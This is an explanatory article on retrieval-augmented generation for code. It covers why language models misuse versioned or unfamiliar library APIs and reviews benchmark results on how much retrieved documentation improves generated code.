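# Retrieval-augmented generation for software libraries a model has not memorised: what it gains and where it fails

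## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and why can a model not simply know a library?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that it did not learn in training. A search program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a request, and the model receives that text along with the request before it writes an answer. Programmers use RAG to get working code for software that appeared too rarely in the model's training data, or only in an outdated form.

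A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing and computer code, adjusting billions of numbers called weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). After training, the weights stay fixed. Everything the model can produce without outside help comes from them. Researchers call the knowledge stored in the weights parametric knowledge, or loosely the model's memory. Nobody can find and correct a single entry in this memory, as one could in a database. The memory also excludes anything written after the training cutoff, the date when the developers stopped collecting text.

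Most code relies on other people's code. A library is a package of reusable code, and its application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that other programs may call. A function does one job when a program calls it by name. Its signature gives its name, its parameters and their order, and any default values. Parameters are slots that the caller fills with values, called arguments, and a default applies when the caller leaves a slot empty.

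Seaborn, for example, is a Python library for drawing statistical charts. Its function `violinplot` draws a violin plot, which shows the spread of a set of measurements as a smooth, bulging outline. A setting called the bandwidth controls the smoothness, and a wider bandwidth smooths out more of the bumps. For years programmers set it through a parameter named `bw`. The signature on seaborn's old reference page includes `bw='scott'`, so the function applies a standard rule of thumb unless the caller supplies something else. The old examples supply numbers, such as `bw=.2` for a narrow bandwidth.

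Libraries change, and their maintainers publish the changes as numbered versions. In seaborn's release notes, *v0.13.0 (September 2023)*, the maintainers deprecated `bw` in favour of two new parameters, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. To deprecate a feature is to advise against using it, usually with a plan to remove it later. It keeps working in the meantime so that existing programs do not break immediately.

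A model that learned from years of code containing `bw` is likely to keep writing `bw`. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 328 Python problems that each specify a library version, includes an example. One problem asks for a function that draws a violin plot with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5, using seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote `bw=1.5` and failed the benchmark's test. This is an anachronistic call, meaning one that is right for some version of a library but not for the version in use.

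### How the search and the model fit together

Suppose the programmer now connects the same model to seaborn's documentation. Software prepares the documentation once, before anyone asks for anything, and begins by splitting it into pieces. For API documentation, the natural piece is one function. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the documentation of four Python libraries this way. Each document holds a description of the function with its signature, a list of parameters and an example of its use, and the documents average between 140 and 310 tokens, depending on the library. Seaborn would yield one document for `violinplot`, another for `boxplot`, and so on.

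The software then builds an index, a form of the collection that makes comparison fast. One kind of index records which words occur in which document. BM25, a long-established scoring formula, uses this kind of index and gives the most weight to words that few documents contain. Another kind uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. A neural network turns each document into one of these lists, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues tried, each list had 3,072 numbers.

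When the request arrives, the search program, or retriever, scores every document by how well it matches. For "draw a violin plot with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5", BM25 would give higher scores to documents that contain "violin" and "bandwidth". An embedding system would turn the request into a list of numbers too and measure how close it is to each of the stored lists. The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring documents. Chen and colleagues set k to five, and Misra and colleagues set it to three.

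A program then pastes the k documents and the request into one text, the prompt, with an instruction to consult the documents. The language model, called the generator, reads the whole prompt and writes its answer. In this case, the retriever should find seaborn's current page for `violinplot`, which marks `bw` as deprecated since 0.13.0 and refers the reader to `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. With that page in its prompt, the model has the information it needs to write the new call.

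Chen and colleagues write the procedure as two functions. With D for the collection of documents, q for the request and sim for the score:

Retriever(D, q, k) = the k documents d in D with the highest sim(q, d)

Result ← Generator(Retriever(D, q, k), q)

The weights stay fixed in both lines. When a new version of seaborn comes out, someone has to rebuild D, but nobody has to retrain the model, which would take much more compute.

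The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, work done mostly at Facebook AI Research. Their collection was Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, in 21 million pieces of 100 words each. They called the index the non-parametric memory, in contrast to the parametric memory in the weights. Their method differed from the plain recipe above in one respect. The generator read the retrieved passages one at a time, and the system then combined the results, giving more influence to passages with higher scores:

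p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

Here x is the question, y the answer, p(z | x) the retriever's probability for a passage, and p(y | x, z) the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. They also trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions. The systems that Chen and colleagues tested instead use ready-made models and put all k documents into one prompt.

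On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time with a generator of 400 million weights. A much larger model, with 11 billion weights, scored 34.5% when answering from memory alone, or 36.6% after extra training aimed at facts. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still got 11.8% right, because the generator fell back on its weights. A model therefore still uses its memory when it has documents in its prompt, which helped with Wikipedia questions but is a hazard with `bw`.

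### What the experiments measure

Studies of RAG for code mostly report a pass rate, the share of tasks that a system solves, as determined by running the code. Chen and colleagues, for instance, counted a task as solved only if the finished code gave the same output as the reference solution. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some researchers sample several for each task. If c of n answers are correct, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers chosen at random from the n is correct. It equals 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Pass@1 is therefore c/n, in effect the chance that a single answer works.

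Recall@k measures the retriever separately, as the share of tasks for which the correct document is among the first k results. It does not evaluate the generated code, so a system can score well on it and still fail its tasks.

To separate the two parts, experimenters add an oracle condition, in which they skip the search and give the model the correct document. Any remaining failure comes from the model or the document. An example shows why all these numbers are necessary. Suppose a retriever finds the right page for 80% of tasks, and a model solves 90% of tasks with the right page and 30% without it. The pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. A better retriever could recover at most 12 of the 22 missing points.

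### Four ways for the knowledge to be missing

The most obvious gap in a model's knowledge of a library is any change made after the training cutoff. The model also tends to know less about releases from shortly before the cutoff, because they have had little time to turn up in other people's code. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that scores on *VersiCode*, a benchmark drawn from more than 300 Python libraries, declined steadily for later release dates between 2015 and 2023.

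A library can also predate a model's training and still be rare in the training text. Chen and colleagues estimated this rarity by counting the public Python files on GitHub that import each library. Fewer than 100,000 files import each of the four libraries they picked (Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy), while more than five million import Pandas. Without documentation, the four models they tested solved on average between 18% and 41% of the tasks on the rarer libraries, compared with 56% on Pandas. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, since the tasks came from the versions current in February 2025 and some of the functions may have been new.

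Private libraries are the extreme case. A company's internal code never enters a public training collection, so the model has seen none of it. Because the code isn't public, these libraries are also the hardest to study. Chen and colleagues say they used uncommon open libraries because they had no access to representative private ones.

The remaining gap exists even though the model's training data included the right answer, because it also included several others. Training mixes code for many versions of a library into one set of weights, usually without labels showing which version each file was for. Misra and colleagues chose versions from within the training period of most of the models they tested, so that the difficulty would be one of "control and disambiguation" and not of missing data. The larger commercial models still solved only about half of the problems, mostly 48% to 51%, and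 the best, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 55.2%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this mixing in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries, including seaborn. For example, a function for solving equations in the machine-learning library PyTorch changed from `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq` in 2019 and to `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021, so the internet has code in all three styles. The researchers took real functions that called one member of a pair, cut each one off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line, 28,125 times per model. When a model wrote one of the two functions in the pair, it chose the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time.

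That figure counts only the completions that used either the old or the new function, which were 9% to 23% of the total, so deprecated calls made up well under a tenth of everything the models wrote. The models are also old now (the best known is GPT-3.5), but the finding about surrounding code has aged better. The models continued in the style of the code they were given, and the date had little effect. If the lines before the gap came from a function that used the old call, the models chose the old call 70% to 90% of the time. If those lines came from a function that used the new call, the share fell to between 9% and 18%.

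Retrieval can in principle help with all four gaps, but it is a complete remedy only where the model has learned almost nothing about the library. For a brand-new, rare or private library, a search can supply the text the model has not seen, provided that someone has written documentation and, for a private library, that the owner has added it to the index. When a model has absorbed several versions, the search must also return the page for the correct version, although the pages for neighbouring versions look almost identical, and the model must then follow that page over its own memory. The same holds for a familiar library that changes after the training cutoff, because the model has learned plenty about the old behaviour and nothing about the change.

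### LibEvoBench: how well models keep versions apart

The largest test of this confusion is *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues), published in June 2026 by a group at Delft University of Technology and the software company JetBrains. It covers PyTorch and two other widely used scientific libraries, NumPy and SciPy. To choose the versions, the group read some 70,000 files in which public projects list the exact library versions they depend on. Many projects used releases well behind the latest, which is why an old call is sometimes the right one. The benchmark includes the ten most-used versions of each library, except for one SciPy release that the group's tools could not process, for a total of 29 versions.

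For each version, they determined which functions existed and with what signatures by checking the official documentation and inspecting the installed library. They counted a function as present only when both sources agreed. Documentation alone would not have been enough. For example, `torch.Size` was in PyTorch from its earliest releases but was not documented until 2024. Functions with the same signature in every version are stable. Those added, removed or altered between versions are evolving, and they make up 33% to 71% of the total, depending on the library.

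The benchmark has about 125,000 samples in three tasks. In API calling, the model sees real code from a project with a known library version and fills in a missing call. In API identification, it gets a description of a function with the name blanked out and has to supply the name. In signature recall, it gets the name and the version and has to list the parameters. A program checks each answer against the tables of what existed when, without running any of the code.

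Thirteen models took part, without a search tool or the extra reasoning text that recent models can write before they answer. Their scores on stable functions stayed level from the oldest version to the newest. Their scores on evolving functions were closer to that level for the oldest versions and fell as the versions became more recent. The table gives the averages for eight of the models.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap | SEUS |
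|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

SEUS, the Software Evolution Understanding Score, is the paper's summary score. It starts with the harmonic mean of the stable and evolving scores, which stays low if either is low. It then subtracts half the standard deviation of the evolving scores across versions and half the rate of anachronistic answers. The exact size of the penalties hardly matters, since the ranking stayed nearly the same under 25 different settings.

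The strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones, and several of the others scored around 12 points lower. These are averages, and the gap varied considerably. GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on signature recall for stable SciPy functions and 80.1 for evolving ones, while GPT-4.1 filled in evolving NumPy calls slightly better than stable ones. A smaller test on Django, Transformers and aiohttp showed the same overall pattern.

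The training cutoff explains only part of the decline. Cipollone and colleagues compared the results with the models' published cutoffs. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 (both August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025) have cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, yet all three still do worse on evolving functions, most of all in the newest versions. Among models whose cutoff falls within the benchmark period, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points over releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of code that existed for each version at the time of training. That seems the most likely explanation, though they did not count the code in any training set, and outsiders cannot.

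Making a model larger does not solve the problem either. Alibaba's three Qwen models have 35, 122 and 397 billion weights and the same training data. The larger ones score higher throughout, but all three curves slope downwards almost in parallel. OpenAI's newer models do better, with a gap of 12.6 points for GPT-4.1 and about 6 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The gap may well keep shrinking, at least for libraries as popular as these. Reasoning helps a little. GPT-5.1's gap on PyTorch grew from 5.2 points at the oldest version to 21.7 at the newest with reasoning, and from 7.5 to 24.8 without it.

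In the API-calling task, adding a description of the wanted function, with its name removed, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version as well gave no measurable gain. Even with reasoning, the version number added only 1.7 to 2.8 points on evolving PyTorch functions. This agrees with an earlier result from Wu and colleagues. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, completed 71.15% of their shortest tasks with the version in the prompt and 71.01% without it. When a programmer writes "use seaborn 0.13.0", the model's weights mostly do not contain what distinguishes that version from others.

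Cipollone and colleagues present the 10 to 20 points as the benefit of documentation, but they had cut the descriptions to at most 600 characters and removed the signatures and every mention of a version. The remaining text indicated which function the programmer had in mind and contained nothing about how that function had changed. The result shows that models use relevant text, but it is a poor guide to what retrieval achieves with full pages and code that has to run, where the measured gains range from small to very large.

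### Errors that nobody notices

Cipollone and colleagues argue against relying on a model to look things up only when it gets stuck. A coding agent, a model that works in steps and can open files, search and run code, consults documentation when something shows that it lacks information. If it has missed a change in a library, it writes the call it knows. That call still exists in the installed version, so the code runs, automatic checks pass, and nothing prompts the agent to search.

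Their data fit this account. When models named the wrong function, it was much more often a real function from the version in question than one found only in other versions, which made up at most 2.5% of answers. They also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and time to reason on all 16,444 PyTorch calling tasks, with the version stated in every prompt, and it never searched.

The seaborn example works the same way. Seaborn's source code for the new version still accepts `bw` and passes the value on to `bw_method`. According to the reference page, `bw_method` treats a number as a multiple of the data's standard deviation, so `bw=1.5` gives a bandwidth of 1.5 standard deviations. `bw_adjust=1.5` instead multiplies the default bandwidth, which is about 0.4 standard deviations for a hundred data points, giving about 0.6. The programmer's request to scale the bandwidth to 1.5 could mean either.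 Both calls produce a chart, though the first is far smoother, and the programmer sees at most a deprecation warning. GPT-4o-mini's answer counted as a failure because Misra and colleagues had written a test that forbids `bw`, which most programmers don't have.

Some outdated calls do raise an error. Misra and colleagues also describe a task for version 3.0.0 of Flask, a library for building websites, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a feature that the maintainers had deprecated in version 2.2 and removed in 3.0.0. That code crashed at once, so an agent able to run it would have seen the error. An outdated call can fail silently for as long as maintainers keep it working, which in some libraries is years. It is harder to say how common silent errors are, because Cipollone and colleagues ran none of the code their models wrote, and a call that their tables mark as wrong may sometimes do the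 job correctly in another way.

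## How much better is the code when documentation is retrieved?

Putting documentation into every prompt is the obvious safeguard against errors that a model does not notice. Experiments since early 2025 show that it usually helps, but the effect ranges from about 40 more tasks solved in every hundred to slightly fewer than without documentation. Much of this variation comes from how researchers built the tests.

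### Rare libraries

Chen and colleagues found some of the largest gains when they tested four less common libraries. Polars is for analysing data, GeoPandas is for analysing geographical data, Ibis gives programmers one way to query many kinds of database, and Ivy puts a common interface over machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. The study drew 1,017 functions from these four libraries and another 139 from Pandas, a popular library included for comparison.

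The researchers made one task from each function. They took an example from the function's documentation, ran it to record the output, and then deleted the line that called the function and everything after it. The model received the remaining lines and the recorded output, and had to write the missing call. For `ivy.add`, the prompt contained the arrays `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 5, 6]` and the result `[5, 7, 9]`.

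The test covered four models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model generated code without documentation, with the five pages that BM25 ranked highest, and with only the correct page (the oracle condition). The table gives the average pass rates of the four models.

| Library | No documentation | Five retrieved pages | Correct page only | Gain from retrieval, in points | Relative gain | Share of failures removed |
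|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% | 75% | 41 | 220% | 50% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 74% | 38 | 195% | 47% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% | 81% | 41 | 189% | 52% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% | 91% | 34 | 83% | 59% |
| Pandas | 56% | 80% | 91% | 24 | 42% | 54% |

The GeoPandas gain is probably a point too low. The paper's table gives GPT-4o-mini the same score on GeoPandas as on Ibis (63%), but a chart in the same paper shows 67% for GeoPandas.

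Chen and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement of 83% to 220%. Those are relative figures, which divide the gain by the starting score. Polars, for example, rose 40.6 percentage points from 18.5%, a relative gain of about 220%. In percentage points, the gains across the four rarer libraries range only from 34 to 41. Relative gains become very large when the starting score is close to zero. DeepSeek's model solved 16 of the 330 Ibis tasks without documentation and 148 with it, which is a relative gain of 825% but a gain of 40 percentage points, similar to the others.

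The last column divides the gain by the share of tasks that the models failed without documentation, which is the largest possible gain. By that measure, the five libraries look similar, including Pandas. On this test, retrieval cut failures by about half, and the rare libraries gained more points mainly because the models had failed more of their tasks.

The gains differ between models, which the averages don't show. On Polars, DeepSeek's model rose from 11% to 65%, while the smaller Qwen model rose from 12% to only 37%. Even when given the correct page, the smaller Qwen solved just 48%. Retrieved pages can also make a model fail tasks it would otherwise pass. This happened to the larger Qwen model on 4% of the tasks from the four rarer libraries, while 47% went from failing to passing.

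Programmers often describe what they want in words, so Chen and colleagues also tested plain-language requests on Polars. GPT-4o wrote a description of each documentation example, and the models had to produce the whole code from it. Retrieval raised the average pass rate from 21% to 43%. That gain is about half the 41 points gained when the models only had to fill in a missing call, although the starting score there was similar, at 18%. Much of the difference comes from the search, which found the correct page for fewer than a third of the plain-language requests.

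### Popular libraries in a particular version

With popular libraries, the difficulty is telling versions apart. *GitChameleon 2.0* tests this with 328 problems, which Misra and colleagues spent about 350 hours writing from the change logs of 26 Python libraries. Each problem concerns one documented change between versions, most often to a function's arguments. The model receives a short problem statement, the version number and some starter code. The researchers then run its answer against hidden tests with exactly that version installed.

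For the retrieval runs, they selected the documentation pages relevant to the problems, one to three per problem and 536 in total, and indexed only those pages. The retriever therefore searched a far smaller collection than the complete documentation of 26 libraries in all their versions, but it still found only about half of the relevant pages. The table shows the ten models for which the paper gives hidden-test scores both with and without retrieval.

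| Model | No documentation | Three retrieved pages | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 55.2% | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 10.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.2% | 43.3% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 48.8% | 4.6 |
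| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 37.8% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% | 3.0 |

The average gain is about 7 points. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with retrieval, 59.4%, which left more than 40% of the problems unsolved. Each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the smallest gains in the table could be due to chance.

The largest gain is doubtful for another reason. Without documentation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.1% when it gave its single most likely answer to each problem, but 46.4% when the researchers let its answers vary and averaged ten runs. Measured from the higher score, its gain would be about 9 points, in line with the others.

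The smaller models made less use of the documentation. Among the ten libraries with the most problems, GPT-4.1 improved on seven, GPT-4.1-mini on five and GPT-4.1-nano on three.

Error messages helped more than documentation did. In a separate experiment, Misra and colleagues ran each answer against a short visible test and, if it failed, showed the model the error and let it try again. GPT-4.1 rose to 63.4% on the hidden tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair to retrieval, because the visible test also reveals something about the expected answer.

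### Changes after the training cutoff

Neither of these experiments separates what a model could have learned in training from what it could not. Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *RustEvo²* for Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. They collected 588 changes to functions, 380 from Rust's standard libraries and 208 from 15 outside packages. For each change, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a programming task, a solution and tests. The task descriptions do not name the function, but the tests check that the answer uses it and gives correct results.

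The researchers then compared 204 tasks about changes from July to October 2023, before the training cutoffs of all the models in the comparison, with 220 tasks about changes from September 2024 to January 2025, after all the cutoffs. Without any information about the functions, five models solved on average 56.1% of the earlier tasks and 32.5% of the later ones. With the correct information in the prompt, they solved 70.9% and 41.4%.

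The information therefore added about 15 points for changes the models could have seen in training, but only 9 for changes they could not have seen. One might expect the reverse. Liang and colleagues suggest that models apply documentation better when they already know something about the function. This is plausible and fits the poor results of the smallest models above, but the two groups contain different functions, and the later ones may be harder.

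The models also solved a third of the later tasks with no information, which is odd. This may be partly because a third of the benchmark concerns functions whose behaviour changed but whose signature did not. A model with no information about the change can still call such a function correctly, and some of its answers will happen to work.

The retrieval test used an embedding search, and GPT-4o-mini summarised the results. On changes after the cutoff, the average for five models rose 13.5 points with retrieval, from 34.9% to 48.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, going from 41.2% to 54.8%.

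Liang and colleagues add that retrieval closes about 60% of the gap between no information and perfect information, and they give a score of 57.7% for perfect information. That claim does not hold up, because the five scores behind the 57.7% are identical to the same models' scores on all 588 tasks, most of which are not about changes after the cutoff. On only the tasks about changes after the cutoff, three of the models scored 41.4%, 42.7% and 46.4% with the correct information in the prompt, and 49.3%, 42.9% and 46.5% with retrieval. There is therefore no sign of a remaining gap for a better search to close.

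Models still failed many tasks when the prompt contained the correct information. With that information, ten models solved an average of 65.8% of tasks on functions that had newly become an official part of Rust, and 38.0% on functions whose behaviour had changed but whose signature had not. In a smaller comparison, also with the information supplied, the models solved 72.2% of tasks on 50 functions that had not changed and 54.6% on 50 that had.

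### A description of the change, and whole programs

*RustEvo²* compares giving the model documentation with giving it nothing, whereas the baseline prompt in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) already describes how the function changed. Adding the documentation to that prompt raised the share of answers that used the updated function from 74.6% to 92.9%. Among those answers, the share that ran rose from 42.6% to 66.4%. Multiplying these averages suggests that the share of all answers that both used the updated function and ran rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

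The least encouraging results come from tasks that need many functions at once. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models from Google and Mistral by having them write 100 complete neural networks from descriptions in each of three libraries. It measured the share of programs that ran without an error. One comparison method was ordinary retrieval, with ten documentation pages in the prompt.

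The share fell from 37.8% to 36.7% with TensorFlow and from 12.2% to 8.3% with PaddlePaddle, a less widely used library, but rose from 17.0% to 22.7% with PyTorch. The pages did improve individual calls. In the PaddlePaddle programs, an automatic checker found 16.9 wrong or missing arguments per ten programs without retrieval and 2.8 with it, though most of that drop came from the smallest Google model. The programs kept crashing for other reasons. In an earlier analysis of 3,677 failures, the same group traced 77% to mismatched array dimensions. A page about one function seldom prevents these errors, because the dimensions depend on the rest of the program.

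A better search recovered some of the benefit. Ma and colleagues also built a system in which the model first lists the functions it expects to need, the retriever looks up each one, and the system then tries to repair any program that crashes. They ran it with and without the search step on two of the models. The search raised the share of programs that ran from 18.0% to 34.5% on PaddlePaddle and from 53.5% to 59.0% on TensorFlow, but lowered it from 46.0% to 44.0% on PyTorch.

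### The results side by side

All gains below are in percentage points. The row for Cipollone and colleagues repeats their result with shortened descriptions, which they supplied directly rather than retrieving.

| Study | Task | Models released | What counts as success | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Polars | Write one missing call | 2024 | Same output as the reference | 18.5% | 59.1% | +40.6 |
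| Chen and colleagues, Pandas | Write one missing call | 2024 | Same output as the reference | 56.3% | 80.0% | +23.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, Polars | Write code from a plain request | 2024 | Same output as the reference | 21.4% | 42.7% | +21.3 |
| *When LLMs Lag Behind* | Use an updated function, with the change described | Includes CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 | Code runs, among answers that use the function | 42.6% | 66.4% | +23.8 |
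| Liang and colleagues | Solve a Rust task on a change after the cutoff | 2024 to early 2025 | Passes tests | 34.9% | 48.4% | +13.5 |
| Misra and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Write code for a stated version | 2025 | Passes hidden tests | 48.5% | 58.5% | +10.0 |
| Misra and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Write code for a stated version | 2025 | Passes hidden tests | 48.8% | 56.1% | +7.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, PyTorch | Write a whole neural network | 2025 to early 2026 | Program runs | 17.0% | 22.7% | +5.7 |
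| Ma and colleagues, TensorFlow | Write a whole neural network | 2025 to early 2026 | Program runs | 37.8% | 36.7% | −1.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, PaddlePaddle | Write a whole neural network | 2025 to early 2026 | Program runs | 12.2% | 8.3% | −3.9 |
| Cipollone and colleagues | Write one missing call | 2025 to 2026 | Same function name | Varies by model | Varies by model | +10 to +20 |

### Why the gains differ so much

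A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, which explains most of the variation in gains among the five libraries of Chen and colleagues, but not the variation between studies. Retrieval removed about half of the failures in their main test, but only about a fifth for GPT-4.1 on *GitChameleon 2.0* and a fifth on the later Rust tasks. PaddlePaddle gained nothing from ordinary retrieval, although it had the lowest starting score in the table.

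The content of the documentation matters more. In their main runs, Chen and colleagues deliberately left on each page the example they had made the task from, including the line the model had to write, to find the upper limit of what retrieval could achieve. A model could therefore pass by copying. The search was also easier, because the code in the prompt matched the code on the page almost word for word.

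They also tested 133 Ivy functions whose documentation has several examples, making sure the example on the page differed from the one in the task. When the models were given the correct page directly, the average pass rate rose from 46% to 74%, which is still a large gain of 28 points. With the matching example on the page, the equivalent gain for all 238 Ivy functions was 49 points. The two sets of functions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about two fifths of the headline gain on Ivy came from having the answer on the page.

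The choice of tasks can inflate the measured gain from documentation. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), for instance, uses tasks that the model fails without help, so its starting score is close to zero by design. In Chen and colleagues' data, the larger Qwen model solved 30% of tasks across the four rarer libraries without documentation and 73% with it, a gain of 43 points. If the researchers had kept only the tasks it failed without documentation, the same answers would have shown a rise from 0% to 68%.

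Misra et al. and Liang et al. introduced a milder selection bias by writing tasks only about functions that had changed, regardless of how models would answer. Everyday programming also involves many functions that have stayed the same for years, and models usually already know the ones in popular libraries. The average benefit over a day's work is therefore probably smaller than these benchmarks suggest.

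The tests also differ in strictness, which changes scores by as much as retrieval does. Without documentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the short visible test on 61.0% of the problems in *GitChameleon 2.0* but the hidden tests on only 50.0%. *GitChameleon 2.0* also reports how often an answer called every function in the reference solution. On that measure, GPT-4.1 gained 5 points from retrieval, half its gain on the hidden tests, while Grok 3 gained 10 points, compared with 6 on the hidden tests.

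A test that requires a particular function can fail code that works. Liang and colleagues describe a task that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved with an older, less safe technique, although Rust had offered a better function for months. A test that checked for the new function would reject that solution. Such tests strongly favour retrieval, because the documentation names the required function.

A test that requires a whole program to run is also harder to pass because every call has to be right. Suppose a program needs six calls and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. The program then works 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. If documentation makes one of the calls certain, the success rate rises only to 0.8⁵ = 33%. On a test where the model has to fill in only that call, the same documentation would raise the score from 80% to 100%.

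### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and none are among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models need less help with popular libraries. Gemini 3 Flash solved almost as many *GitChameleon 2.0* problems without documentation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with it. Misra and colleagues published no retrieval score for Gemini 3 Flash, so we don't know how much documentation would help it. It would probably help somewhat, since short descriptions still helped the newer models that Cipollone and colleagues tested.

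*Code-QA-Bench* (2026) found a smaller benefit from documentation when models could also read a library's source code. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions about well-known Python libraries. They scored between 0.56 and 0.68 from memory alone. Reading the source code added 0.23 on average, and reading the documentation as well added another 0.07. The benchmark tests question answering, not code writing, but programming tools increasingly give models access to the source, which already contains some of what the documentation offers.

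None of this applies to a company's private library or one released last week. Without documentation, a newer model should do as badly on these as an older one, and have as much room to improve. It is less certain how much of that improvement documentation can provide. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), even giving models the exact specifications of the right functions did not consistently work as well as training them further on the library.

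## Which parts of the documentation help the model?

The specifications in *To See is Not to Master* gave each function's signature and a description of what it does, but no example of a call. Models do much better with an example. Two groups of researchers have measured how much each part of a documentation page contributes, one by giving models the parts separately and the other by deleting parts from complete pages. Both found that examples usually matter most, but the second group also found a case in which models did better without them.

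### One part at a time

Researchers at New York University and its Shanghai campus built *NovelAPIBench* to find out what a model is missing when it fails on an unfamiliar function. They took 21 Python libraries, including PyTorch, pandas and SciPy, and compared the last release before December 2023 with a recent one. Functions that were new, or whose signatures had changed, became candidates. For each one the researchers assembled four kinds of information:

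- the signature, with the function's full name and the type, default and meaning of each parameter
- up to three usage examples, which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote from the documentation
- a prose description of how the function behaves, typically about 300 words long
- the source code, typically about 26 lines

GPT-5-mini also wrote the tasks. Each has a description that does not name the function, and some code with a gap in it. One task asks for a filter that removes high frequencies from an audio signal, and the reference solution calls `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a new function in diffusers, a library for generating images and audio. An answer passes if the program runs, calls the intended function, and makes calls that match those in the reference solution, so a model that writes its own working filter fails.

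The researchers kept a task only if the model under test failed it three times without help and GPT-5-mini solved it at least once in three attempts with all four kinds of information. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions from 20 of the libraries. They then put different parts of the documentation directly into the prompt, without a search step.

| Information in the prompt | Pass rate |
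|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description | 3.2% |
| Function name only | 20.4% |
| Signature | 43.0% |
| Signature and description | 46.9% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Signature and source code | 58.1% |
| Signature, description and source code | 60.7% |
| Examples | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| All four | 71.4% |

Giving the model only examples scores within about 4 points of giving it everything. An example call already contains the function's name and shows where the arguments go, so it includes much of the signature. With examples, 88% of the model's answers contained a call to the right function, and 76% of those answers passed. With the signature, the figures were 73% and 59%. Examples therefore helped the model more than the signature did, both in choosing the function and in calling it correctly. They still led when a search supplied the information, although every score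 fell.

The 3.2% for descriptions understates their value because the prompt that contained only the description did not include the function's name, and a model can rarely guess the name of a function it has never seen. A fairer measure is the gain from adding the description to the signature, which was 3.9 points for this model and between 0.1 and 5.2 points for the five others tested. That is still very little for 300 words, and it fits the result in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, where a description of a change was often not enough for a model to produce code that ran.

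Source code helped more than the signature in *NovelAPIBench*, but it can also lower a model's score. *To See is Not to Master* tested two recent libraries, ndonnx, for array calculations, and numba-cuda, for running Python on Nvidia's graphics chips. On numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 16.0% of the tasks with no documentation and 25.0% with the specifications of the functions it needed. Adding those functions' source code cut the score to 5.1%. On ndonnx, the source code made almost no difference. Length may explain part of the contrast between the two papers, because *NovelAPIBench* left out any function with more than 12,000 characters of source code, but neither paper tested this.

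### Were the examples too close to the tasks?

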